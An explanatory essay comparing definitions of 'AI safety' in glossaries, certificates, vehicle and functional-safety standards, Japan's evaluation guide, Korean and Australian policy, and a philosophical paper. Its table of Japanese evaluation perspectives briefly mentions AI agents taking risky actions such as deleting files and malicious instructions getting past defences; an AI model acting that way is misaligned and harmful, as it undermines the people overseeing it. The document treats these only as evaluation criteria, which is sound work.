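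The *AI Safety* entry also contains a leftover drafting note in which the writer explains that they adjusted a section for "TOFU readers". TOFU is marketing shorthand for "top of the funnel", meaning people who have just begun to consider a purchase. The entry may still be accurate, but its writer had prospective customers in mind, not auditors.

A reader can sometimes work out the earliest possible date of an undated page from its references. The newest survey in IBM's footnotes is from May 2024, so this version of the page cannot be older than that, although it could be much newer. Prefactor gives a review date of 20 March 2026. It also labels its wording a "canonical definition", but the label adds nothing unless other people have agreed to use the definition.

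Even a well-kept glossary can have versions that give different release dates and numbers of terms. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) updates its list regularly, and its *101 AI governance key terms for 2025* reports that the list grew from 61 concepts to more than 100. The web version, *Key terms for AI governance* (2023), lists 99 terms and gives October 2023 as the original publication date. An older PDF, *Key Terms for AI Governance*, gives June 2023 as the original release date.

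A university website still hosts that PDF. Its definition of safety is better than most because it covers harm to individuals, society, property and the environment, but anyone who finds it through a search should check whether IAPP has since changed the wording. The simplest way to guard against later changes is to copy the full definition into the contract or policy, with the date, instead of linking to a page.

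### When the label and the definition part ways

A publisher's definition may not match what it sells under the same name. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* includes a ten-module course and an exam with six questions on each module. Only one module has "safety" in its title, and that title also includes security. Another covers ethics, transparency and explainability, which fits Schorr's definition well. The rest include cloud security, data security and privacy, threats, and introductions to AI. Judging by the titles, about 12 of the 60 questions come from modules that Schorr's definition clearly covers.

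eSecurity Planet's *Cloud Security Alliance Wins 2026 SC Award for AI Security Certification* (2026) calls the credential "Trusted AI Security Expert". This is a mistake, but arguably a better description of the course.

The history explains some of the mismatch. In a 2024 post for the alliance, *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Ken Huang wrote that the alliance's AI Safety Initiative would focus on security at first and cover both subjects in the long term. He also observed that security had well-defined terms while AI safety lacked common definitions. This doesn't make the certificate bad, but an employer who wants staff to learn to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice should read the module list before paying for it.

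### What a glossary is good for

Glossaries are most useful when they help people in one sector record the same event in the same way. HSCC uses the term "adverse AI event" for any case in which AI contributed to injuring a patient or putting one at risk, and for near misses that call for an inquiry. The event need not involve an attack. Harm from unauthorised access or manipulation falls under "AI cybersecurity", but staff may log an attack that hurts a patient under both terms. A nurse who sees a wrong dose can report it without first deciding whether it was an AI safety issue. For consistent reporting, HSCC's entry is more practical than any of the eight definitions above.

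The HSCC glossary needs careful reading because it gives many terms a basic and an advanced definition, and some of the advanced ones contain duties. The entry for AI red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, calls for such tests before deployment and at least once a year for high-risk and critical systems. A hospital that attaches this glossary to a supplier's contract might also agree to an annual test without realising it.

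Finance has a similar project. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* announced a shared AI lexicon on the grounds that inconsistent terms had made governance and oversight harder. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, the lexicon's compilers drew on existing publications, including academic ones. The *Glossary of AI Terms* (2026) from AICPA, an accountants' body, is more modest. It accepts that definitions vary and offers its list as the reference for AICPA's own material on AI. An organisation can make its own terms consistent in this way without waiting for the industry to agree.

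Vendor glossaries can help buyers decide what to ask suppliers. Credo AI, for example, names seven areas of AI safety, from alignment to misuse prevention. A buyer can ask any supplier that calls its product safe which of these areas it has tested, on which version of the product, and with what results.

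## Whether to include the limits of the system

Credo AI's glossary requires AI systems to "operate as intended", but a system can do that and still hurt someone. Suppose a carmaker trains a perception model to recognise objects in camera images, using pictures of people, vehicles, dogs and cows, but no deer. If the model then misclassifies a deer on the road as a bush, the car could hit it at full speed and injure a passenger, even though the camera, the computer and the code all worked as their designers intended.

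A definition of AI safety would include this crash only if it covered the limits of the system as well as breakdowns.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers are inconsistent in how they use the words "error", "fault" and "failure" for things that go wrong inside a system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a 2017 vocabulary for systems and software engineering, which defines an error as a human action or a state of the system that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the form the error takes in the software. A failure is the system's inability to do its job within specified limits, and it can happen when the system runs into the fault. For example, a programmer confuses miles with kilometres (an error), so the code contains a wrong conversion (a fault), and the car brakes too late (a failure).

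Road-vehicle engineers use a different order. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example of ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles. It treats "AI errors" as results of faults and other causes, so an error is closer to a wrong output than to a programmer's mistake. If a software team and a vehicle team both report "12 errors this month", they may be counting different things. A company that uses these words in its policy should state which vocabulary it follows.

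Faults can be random or systematic. A memory chip that wears out has a random hardware fault, and the chip in another car may be fine. A wrong conversion from miles to kilometres in the software is a systematic fault. Every car with that software has the fault until somebody changes the code.

The missing deer is a functional insufficiency rather than either of these. A functional insufficiency is a limit in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. Slides by Simkin (2021) explain that ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on this subject, recognises two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is an incomplete description of what the system should do, such as a list of animals to recognise that omits deer. A performance insufficiency means that the system can't do what the description asks well enough, as when a camera's resolution is too low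 to show a deer at dusk.

Whether leaving out deer counts as a fault depends on the specification. If the specification listed deer and an engineer forgot to load the pictures, the car has a systematic fault. If nobody thought of deer, the car has an insufficiency of specification, even though the passenger's injury is the same in both cases.

One good reason not to limit a definition to faults is that a company could then reduce its number of safety problems by writing a shorter specification. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has this weakness if a company uses it alone. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. They point out that ISO 26262 covers potholes only if the system's description includes a requirement about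 them, such as slowing down on bad roads. Without this requirement, a car that speeds through a pothole does not count as malfunctioning.

### What a definition limited to faults overlooks

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a car's hardware develops 10 dangerous faults per billion hours, and someone drives it for 20 hours. In that time the car meets 50 people, animals or objects that it must recognise to avoid a collision. Its camera system misses an average of 1 in 10,000 such obstacles.

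| Cause | Rate (invented) | Exposure (invented) | Expected events per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | 10 per billion hours | 20 hours | 0.0000002 |
| Missed object | 1 in 10,000 encounters | 50 encounters | 0.005 |

The expected number of missed objects for the car is 25,000 times the expected number of hardware faults. For a fleet of 100,000 such cars, the expected totals are 500 missed objects and 0.02 hardware faults, so a safety record that counted only hardware faults would probably be empty.

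A missed object doesn't always cause an accident, since the driver may brake or the deer may run off. But even if only 1 in 1,000 misses ended in a crash and every hardware fault did, the misses would still cause 25 times as many crashes. For the two rows of the table to be equal, the camera system would have to miss only one object in 250 million. The calculation leaves out systematic faults such as programming mistakes. A faults-only definition would cover these too, but their frequency is much harder to estimate.

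A second sensor would help a lot if it failed independently of the camera. If it had the same miss rate as the camera, both would miss the same object once in 100 million encounters. That would lower the expected number of misses to 0.0000005, which is two and a half times the number of hardware faults.

Werling and colleagues do a similar calculation for three sensors and a car that brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In their example, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. They allow for the small sample by estimating the miss rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, which gives an estimate of about 1.1 failures to brake in 100,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete car, they would need about 100,000 stops without a failure.

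The result depends on their assumption that the sensors fail independently. They consider this reasonable for a first analysis because the camera, lidar (a laser scanner) and radar work in different ways. It would be unreasonable for two models trained on the same list of animals, since neither would recognise a deer if the list left it out.

A definition of AI safety can include the limits of the system without treating every weakness as a safety problem. If a car's voice assistant plays the wrong song, it has reached a limit, but nobody gets hurt. The definition can cover, for example, "harm that the system causes, whether or not anything in it has failed".

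### Functional safety outside the car industry

The term "functional safety" doesn't settle whether a system's limits count. It comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) reproduces that standard's definition of functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on the "correct functioning" of safety-related systems and other measures that reduce risk. For example, a factory press might have a light barrier that stops it when a hand comes too close. The press is the "equipment under control", and stopping it is the safety function.

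Suppose the barrier is a camera with an AI model that doesn't recognise hands in black gloves. A car engineer might say that it is functioning correctly, because the model does what its training prepared it to do, and that the problem with gloves falls under ISO 21448. Werling and colleagues report that engineers outside the car industry count a sensor's insufficiency as part of functional safety, and add that nobody intends a system to misdetect a pedestrian. The parties to a contract that promises "functional safety" may therefore disagree about whether it covers the problem with gloves.

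IEC 61508 also limits where designers can use AI. It gives each safety function a safety integrity level based on how dependable the function has to be. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) reports that the standard does not recommend AI at level 2 or above, because AI can make a system harder to understand, predict and test. The paper also names standards for nuclear plants and aircraft software that ban AI at high integrity levels. It found only one safety standard that allows AI, ISO 26262, and only because that standard doesn't mention AI.

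TR 5469 is an attempt to give developers something more useful than a ban. It covers three uses of AI:

- **AI inside a safety function.** A model watches the press and stops it when it sees a hand.
- **A conventional safety function that guards equipment under AI control.** A simple speed limiter slows a robot arm, whatever the AI commands.
- **AI as a tool for designing or developing a safety function.** A model helps an engineer write the code for an ordinary emergency stop.

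The AI's limits matter most in the first case, because a hand the AI misses is unprotected. In the second case, the conventional guard can catch the AI's mistakes. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, apply this idea to a model that estimates how full a car's battery is. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, uncontrollable overheating. They add a simple non-AI monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block the model's output. Unless the monitor can step in for every way the model can fail, some of the safety requirements stay with the model.

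ISO/IEC TR 5469 also sorts applications by technology class and usage level. The technology class reflects how far developers can use existing functional safety standards to show that the AI is safe enough. For Class I, those standards are sufficient. Where developers can't use them directly to show this, TR 5469 offers a three-stage method in which they choose the properties the system needs, such as robustness, and derive acceptance criteria for each stage.

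The decision to include a system's limits often depends on whether anyone understands the process that the model represents. Engineers know how temperature affects the pressure in a sealed tank, so they can check a model of it against the physics. No formula describes what a deer looks like, so a perception model learns this from examples, and ISO/IEC warns that training can overemphasise common cases and overlook rare but critical ones.

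The usage level reflects the AI's task and its final impact on the system. Levels A1, A2 and C, for example, include AI that performs a function itself and AI that acts as a safety mechanism. TR 5469 combines classes and levels into a qualitative overview of relative risk. This helps a company decide which projects to examine first, but it doesn't provide a testable failure rate.

TR 5469 avoids the trouble that the two meanings of risk cause in TR 24028. It defines both, labels one "functional safety" and the other "organizational", and states that it uses only the first from then on. A company could copy this approach in its own policy.

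As a Technical Report, TR 5469 can't set requirements. Nemko, a testing and certification company, describes it as a foundation for a later Technical Specification, TS 22440, which can. The new series has three parts:

- **Part 1, requirements.** DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, lists almost the same three uses of AI, but adds AI that helps to verify safety functions. Developers are to use the document together with the functional safety standards for their field. The German project began in February 2025.
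- **Part 2, guidance.** ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 2* entered the work programme on 6 May 2024.
- **Part 3, examples.** ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was a committee draft in April 2026, when the period for comments closed.

If a supplier claims to comply with "TS 22440", the buyer should ask which part the supplier means and whether it used a draft or a published edition.

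### How ISO/PAS 8800 combines faults and limits

ISO's Publicly Available Specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is the most useful model for a definition that includes both faults and limits. It builds on the two older vehicle standards.

| Cause of harm | Example | Older standard | What ISO/PAS 8800 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware fault | A worn-out chip corrupts the model's output | ISO 26262 | Adapts or extends the relevant clauses for AI |
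| Systematic fault | A programming mistake in the software that runs the model | ISO 26262 | Adapts or extends the relevant clauses for AI |
| Functional insufficiency | The training data contain no deer | ISO 21448 | Extends the concepts and adds a model of causes |

ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on sensors and software that give the car a good picture of its surroundings. It doesn't apply to an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, but ISO/PAS 8800 does. Skoglund and colleagues therefore used ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for their battery model and left out ISO 21448.

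ISO/PAS 8800 also defines AI more narrowly than the general vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. Under its definition, quoted in *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), an AI model produces inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A carmaker that combined the ISO/IEC 22989 definition with the ISO/PAS 8800 process might end up applying the process to ordinary rule-based software.

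The specification defines its safety terms in clause 3, which has the exact wording of its definition of "AI safety". The scope statement, which ISO publishes free of charge, describes what the document covers. The aim is an "absence of unreasonable risk", similar to freedom from intolerable risk in Guide 51. The risk may come from random hardware errors, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies" of AI elements in the vehicle, so AI safety in this sense clearly includes the limits of the system. The scope excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle, and the document gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI.

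Summaries are a risky substitute for the text. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence Are Addressed* (2025) says that developers deal with malfunctions by adapting parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262. ISO (2024) named those parts in a draft, but the published introduction refers to the whole series.

**From root cause to hazardous behaviour.** ISO/PAS 8800 traces functional insufficiencies through a chain of cause and effect. UL Solutions illustrates it with an animal missing from the training data, and the deer crash fits the same pattern:

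1. The root cause is an incomplete specification of the training data, which doesn't mention deer.
2. The model therefore has a functional insufficiency, because it can't recognise a deer.
3. A deer on the road is the triggering condition, the circumstance that exposes the insufficiency.
4. The model makes an AI error by labelling the deer as a bush.
5. The car shows hazardous behaviour by keeping its speed.

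The chain is useful because engineers can break it in several places. They can add pictures of deer to the training data, allow automated driving only on fenced motorways, or install a radar that makes the car brake for any large object. A team that recorded the crash only as "model error" might retrain the model and never consider the fence or the radar.

**The AI safety life cycle.** The specification organises the work as a cycle that continues after the car is on sale:

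1. Engineers take the safety requirements that the vehicle team has assigned to the AI system. They define its input space, meaning the surroundings and the kinds of data it has to handle.
2. They turn these into more detailed AI safety requirements and trace each one to an assigned requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of trouble.
3. They choose the AI technology and the architecture, including any backup or monitor.
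4. They specify, collect and check the data.
5. They test the model and the complete AI system, and analyse the causes and effects of the errors they find.
6. After release, they collect data from the road, reassess the risk, and retrain and reapprove the model if necessary.

According to Hawkins, if an AI system meets its requirements for only part of the input space, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. For example, a model that recognises deer only in daylight might still be acceptable in a car that drives itself only in daylight.

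He also uses a stop-sign detector to show how a target for the vehicle becomes a requirement for a model. The vehicle team first decides how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. It uses the number of signs a car is likely to meet to work out how often the system may miss a single sign. It then considers how many camera images, or frames, the car needs to be sure of a sign, and how much distance it needs to stop. The model must therefore detect stop signs within 80 metres correctly in 95% of frames. Two other requirements limit false detections to about 1% of frames and position errors to 1.2 metres.

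The car has many chances to see each stop sign, so a 5% miss rate is less serious than it sounds. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second (both invented figures), it would take about 170 frames over those 80 metres. False detections look worse on the same assumptions, because if they occurred in 1% of frames, there would be one about every three seconds. The software that makes the driving decisions has to filter them out by comparing frames and using other information.

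The 95% requirement is weak if a tester reads it as an average over all frames. A model could recognise 19 of 20 signs in every frame where they appear, miss the twentieth in every frame, and still score about 95%. The car would then run one stop sign in 20. The requirement needs a second condition, such as a limit on the share of signs that the model may miss in every frame.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers write an assurance argument for their own project instead of meeting a failure rate set for every AI system. They start with a claim, such as "the model is safe enough for this car", divide it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence and stated assumptions. ISO explains that the applications are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements.

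In the deer example, one of the smaller claims might be that the training data include every large animal found on the roads where the car will drive. The evidence could be a list from a wildlife agency and a count of the pictures of each animal. A reviewer can challenge this claim more easily than a general statement that the data are "representative". The weakness of the approach is that it depends on the reviewer's ability to find flaws in the argument.

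### Where the AI component's target comes from

Hazard analysis and risk analysis are outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. ISO leaves them to the vehicle team, which works with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific documents. That team would, for example, have to establish that hitting a deer is a hazard and determine how often it may happen.

Werling and colleagues object that this depends on work that the older standards don't explain how to do. They say ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets and assigned some of these to the AI component. ISO 21448 suggests such a division for highly automated cars but is vague about the method. ISO 26262 doesn't help much either, because it calls for engineers to fix every error they identify. There will always be more errors to fix, since no current perception system detects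 every pedestrian within 50 metres in every condition.

The problem is less serious when a human driver is ready to take over. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system with a simple limit on how hard it can steer. The driver can correct a gentle drift, so one failure per 1,000 hours might be acceptable, and a carmaker can confirm that rate in road tests. The BMW system lets drivers look away in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, so its sensors and software have to handle much more on their own. Its targets are therefore far stricter, and road tests alone can't confirm them in a reasonable time.

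One reply is that the division of work is sensible. How many deer a camera is allowed to miss depends on the car's speed, brakes and other sensors, so a document about AI components could hardly set the number. The life cycle also lets developers send a requirement back if the model can't meet it. Skoglund and colleagues describe how the vehicle team may then restrict where the car drives or add a second sensor.

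Nolte and colleagues agree that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves a gap, and they propose starting from the car's behaviour before asking which technology might fail. In their hypothetical example, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The vehicle team identifies the dangerous behaviour as driving past the parked cars too fast to stop. It then finds that the specification doesn't mention hidden areas where a person might be standing. The AI team must therefore use training data that contains labelled hidden areas.

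This method would probably have found the missing deer too. But Nolte and colleagues leave the risk assessment out of their example, so it shows which data to collect but not how many misses are acceptable. Hawkins's example goes further by ending with percentages, but he doesn't give the permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles or the calculation that leads from it to 95%. Werling and colleagues themselves answer the objection most completely, by estimating the risk for the whole car in simulation and checking which uncertainties affect it most.

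Their objection is convincing for highly automated cars, but it is no reason to leave limits out of a definition. It does mean that a supplier's claim to comply with ISO/PAS 8800 is incomplete evidence of safety. A buyer should also ask what target the AI component had to meet, who set it, and how they derived it from the risk for the whole vehicle.

Hazard ratings can also hide a system's limits. ISO 26262 combines the severity of an injury, how often the situation occurs and how easily people can control it into a rating from A to D. Anything below A gets the label QM, for "quality management", and needs no special safety measures under that standard. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers often take QM to mean that a component can't be dangerous.

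They examine a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the AI wrongly judges a road to be suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. Under ISO 26262, they labelled this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they found that severe injuries were possible and that the risk needed further assessment. They then assumed the risk was above the acceptable level, so the example doesn't show how often such components are dangerous. But it is enough to show that a company shouldn't exempt a component from its AI safety process just because it has a QM label.

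*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which concerns whether a model's behaviour fits human values. It also examines slow responses, which could delay steering, and concludes that the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for these models. A slow response is a good example of a functional insufficiency, since the model's steering advice may be correct but arrive too late to use.

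### Which edition to cite

ISO has decided to revise the specification, and moved it to stage 90.92, "to be revised", on 10 February 2026, according to the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute. The same entry lists two proposed successors, ISO/PAS 8800-1 and 8800-2, both abandoned. ISO recorded the end of the second proposal on 16 March 2026. The 2024 edition remains published, but the form of the revision remains open.

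For now, the edition to cite is ISO/PAS 8800:2024. ISO's page labels it "International Standard to be revised", but it is still a Publicly Available Specification. ISO must convert or withdraw it by December 2030, when its six-year limit ends.

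## Whether to include fairness, privacy and transparency

The vehicle standards differ on which causes of harm they cover, but they are mainly concerned with injuries on the road. Some definitions of AI safety also cover unfair decisions, leaked personal data and systems that nobody can explain. Japan's AI safety institute includes all three, so its evaluation guide is a good example of what a broad definition involves.

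### The Japanese guide

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) is for companies that develop or provide AI systems, mainly those that use large language models. It defines "AI Safety" as a state that combines safety, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency, all based on a "human-centric" approach, which mainly means respecting human rights. Safety and fairness reduce the risks AI poses to society. Privacy protection prevents improper use of personal data, and security deals with vulnerabilities and outside attacks. Transparency means people can verify the system and get appropriate information about it.

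The definition therefore has six elements: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency. The institute points out that "safety" is only one element of "AI Safety". Safety on its own means avoiding damage to people's lives, bodies, minds and property, and to the environment. These are roughly the harms in Guide 51, with mental harm stated explicitly.

Japanese readers can easily tell the two terms apart because the broad one uses the English loanword (*sēfuti*) and the element uses the ordinary Japanese word (*anzensei*). In English, the terms differ only by the capital letter and the "AI" in front. If a supplier promises "safety as defined in the Japanese guide", the buyer should ask whether this means one element or all six.

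The institute uses the elements to choose ten "evaluation perspectives", and a revision in July 2026 added an eleventh with two parts.

| Perspective | Elements it serves | What an evaluator looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | Human-centricity, safety, fairness | The system refuses to help with terrorism or cyberattacks |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Human-centricity, safety, transparency | Different systems give the same answer to a factual question |
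| Fairness and inclusion | Human-centricity, fairness, transparency | Answers stay the same when only a person's irrelevant attributes change |
| High-risk and unintended use | Human-centricity, safety | No dangerous output when someone uses the system outside its purpose |
| Privacy protection | Privacy protection | Nobody can recover personal details from the training data |
| Security | Security | Malicious instructions do not get past the defences |
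| Explainability | Transparency | People can check the basis for an answer, as far as is technically reasonable |
| Robustness | Safety, transparency | Stable output despite typing errors or garbled text |
| Data quality | Safety, fairness, transparency | Training data in good order, with a record of their origin |
| Verifiability | Transparency | People can check the system from training through to use |
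| Observation and control: autonomous behaviour | Human-centricity, security, transparency | People can detect and stop risky actions, such as deleting files |
| Observation and control: outside systems | Safety, privacy protection, security, transparency | No harmful requests or leaks to other systems |

Some of the example checks are weak. Two language models can give the same answer to a factual question because they learned the same mistake.

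Only five of the original ten perspectives address the safety element. The other five could take up half of an AI safety evaluation, although the institute mentions that poor security could cause injuries. "Fairness and inclusion" also covers readability, and one of its example checks is a score for correct grammar, so a chatbot that gives accurate medical advice in clumsy sentences would lose marks in an AI safety evaluation.

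The evaluation is narrower than the definition in one respect, though, because the 2025 guide concentrates on a system's direct effects on its end users. If a CV-screening tool ranks a woman lower for being a woman, that seems an obvious case for the fairness element, but the end user is the recruiter. The institute calls effects on other people in society, such as the applicant, "socio-technical problems" and says that methods for evaluating them are still under discussion.

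The 2026 revision widens the scope to outside networks, databases and services that a system can reach. It also includes indirect effects where appropriate, but only for AI agents, which plan and carry out actions themselves. For an ordinary screening tool, the applicant is still outside the main scope. A company that adopts the Japanese definition to protect applicants will have to add them to its own evaluation.

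### Where the Japanese wording came from

The institute took most of its wording from the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two Japanese ministries publish. The Guidelines contain ten principles, seven of which call for cooperation between everyone involved in an AI system. The institute kept six of these seven and left out accountability, on the grounds that companies achieve it by checking the other six, assigning responsibilities and disclosing information. It also left out the remaining three principles: education, fair competition and innovation.

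The guide credits the whole definition to the Guidelines but gives page numbers only for the six individual elements. The institute probably assembled the definition from those passages, so anyone who quotes it should cite the institute's guide instead of the Guidelines.

A note to the Japanese definition adds that risks to society include physical, psychological and economic ones. The note draws on the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which defines AI safety as the "understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". That definition covers deliberate and accidental harms, whether they affect one person or the whole world. The UK paper also lists social harms, which the Japanese note leaves out, perhaps because "risks to society" seemed to cover them.

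The UK definition doesn't name fairness, privacy or transparency. The UK institute's evaluation plans do mention bias and privacy harms, but only as examples of harm. The UK definition is therefore broad in a different way from the Japanese one, which lists qualities a system should have.

If a bank's model correctly turns down a loan application but the bank can't explain the decision, the missing explanation is itself an AI safety problem under the Japanese definition. Under the UK definition, it is one only if someone can show that it harmed the applicant or could harm others.

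The UK department called its wording a working definition. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, later renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Japanese guide still cites the original paper.

The latest version of the guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), is version 1.20, dated 7 July 2026. Its definition is the same as in version 1.10 of March 2025, except that it now cites version 1.2 of the Guidelines. The ministries published that version of the Guidelines on 31 March 2026, according to Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026). The institute's web page lists version 1.20 of the guide only in Japanese. An English-speaking company can still quote the definition from version 1.10, but it will need a translation of version 1.20's new checks for agents.

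### Narrow and broad definitions in Korea

Yoo and colleagues compared definitions from standards bodies, international organisations and national AI safety institutes, using sources up to October 2024. They found no agreed concept of AI safety. People used the term interchangeably with AI trustworthiness, ethics and responsibility, despite their different meanings. The researchers wanted a clearer scope so that the Korean government could avoid duplicating existing policies and find problems that no policy covered.

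They solved this by separating a narrow definition of AI safety from a broad one, as an earlier Korean study had done for software safety. In that study, narrow software safety meant preventing accidents caused by software errors, while the broad version meant being prepared for many kinds of danger to people's lives and bodies.

For AI, even the narrow definition covers fairness, because Yoo and colleagues treat it as a technical property of the system. The broad definition adds accountability, which requires a developer or provider to disclose risks and incidents to the people concerned and to compensate them when a failure causes damage. Privacy belongs mainly to the broad definition, which includes leaks of personal data among the wider side effects for which providers are responsible.

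Yoo and colleagues draw different policies from each:

- **Narrow definition:** The government invests in technology that prevents malfunctions, protects data and models from cyberattacks, and makes models easier to explain. It also prepares for longer-term risks by developing tests for the most advanced models and ways to control AI agents.
- **Broad definition:** The government considers regulation and other non-technical measures against deepfakes, false information and copyright infringement. It also prepares for AI errors that spread through finance, transport, energy and healthcare, and makes developers and providers accountable for preventing accidents and dealing with the consequences.

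They add that technical measures can't guarantee safety, and recommend third-party certification and audits, as well as insurance. They also call for a public discussion about how much risk is tolerable, which neither definition specifies.

Bias in a company's CV-screening tool is a safety problem under both Korean definitions, but what the company has to do about it differs. Under the narrow definition, its engineers would find the cause and correct the model. Under the broad definition, the company would also have to inform the rejected applicants and perhaps compensate them.

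The word "narrow" can easily mislead, because a definition can limit either the harms it covers or their causes. Guide 51 limits the harms. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* includes any kind of harm to individuals, but only if it is unintended. Accidental bias against women would fit that definition and fall outside Guide 51. A company that says it has adopted "a narrow definition" therefore still needs to explain what it has left out.

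### Australia's change of title

The Australian government used the word "safety" for a broad set of duties, then dropped it from the title of its later guidance. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) contained ten "guardrails" for organisations that develop or use AI. On 21 October 2025, the government published the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which has six practices instead.

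Lee Hickin, the centre's executive director, said that it had reviewed the standard with industry and "streamlined" the guardrails. The law firm Maddocks also describes the aim as a more accessible framework. These accounts explain why the list is shorter, but not why the title changed. The detailed version, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), still has sections on bias, on preventing harm and on how AI harms people, so the change doesn't mean that the government has stopped treating bias as a problem.

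The old title was never very precise. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources defines fairness, transparency and "responsible AI" in its glossary for the standard, but not "safety" or "AI safety". The entry for risk combines ISO's general meaning with "chance of harm". A company that adopted the standard in 2024 would still have had to write its own definition of safety.

It is unclear whether the guidance replaces the standard. The department says the guidance "evolves" the standard, and CSIRO, the science agency that worked on the text, calls the guidance the first update in *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*. The law firm White & Case says in *Australia launches new AI guidance* that the guidance replaces the standard, and finds this "somewhat surprising" after only 12 months. If a contract refers to the Australian standard, the parties should agree whether they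 mean the ten guardrails or the six practices.

Australia's new title suggests that a company could call its whole programme "responsible AI", with separate parts for fairness, privacy and transparency, and use "safety" only for injury and damage. The programme would still cover all these topics, and an engineer who reads "safety incident" in a report would know that it refers to injury or damage.

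### The case for a broad definition

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in detail for defining AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harm from AI. They think a good definition should explain what the accepted research in the field has in common and help to reduce harm.

They argue that only the aim of preventing harm connects projects as different as detecting unusual inputs and asking whether intelligent machines would seek power. Most technical research studies existing models, so a definition limited to future catastrophes would leave out much of the accepted work. It would also separate problems that have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both. Researchers who learn to filter one may well learn something about the other.

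For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. One chooses projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Another considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first to prevent the most harm, because the other two reject some useful projects without comparing how much harm they would prevent. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

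This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the first community as one that already chooses projects by the right standard. A real committee with a broad definition might choose whatever is easiest to measure or has recently been in the news, and could then do worse than a well-run committee with a narrow one. The argument shows that a definition shouldn't rule out useful work in advance, but not that people will choose better once the definition is broad.

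The paper is also about a research field rather than a company policy. A research funder can include fairness in its field and still reject every fairness project in a given year, but a company that includes fairness in its safety policy has to address it for each relevant product.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also respond to the worry that their definition is so broad that it's trivial. It excludes, for example, questions about who may legitimately hold power and about justice for people AI has already harmed. It also excludes transparency work done only because people deserve an explanation. The bank's unexplained loan decision might therefore fall outside their definition, though it falls inside the Japanese one.

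*AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024) makes a better argument for transparency. It warns that if AI safety doesn't require transparency, harm that is hard to see can pass as safe. If a CV-screening tool is biased against women, each woman it rejects knows only about her own rejection, and nobody can see the pattern without comparing the results for all applicants. This is a good reason for a safety policy to require access to results and records, but a weaker reason to count every missing explanation as a safety failure.

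### Whether a broad definition dilutes priorities

A common objection to a broad definition is that less serious problems will take time away from dangerous ones. Suppose a hospital's AI safety team can investigate ten reports a week. Under a narrow definition, it receives eight, all about possible injuries. Under a broad definition, it also receives 32 complaints about confusing explanations and biased wording. If the team takes the 40 reports in random order, each report of a possible injury has a one in four chance of being investigated that week.

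Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss a version of this objection about catastrophic risks. They reply that a broad definition removes the automatic priority of such risks but doesn't give them a lower priority. If work on catastrophes prevents the most harm, it will still come first. They suspect it won't, but their reply doesn't depend on this.

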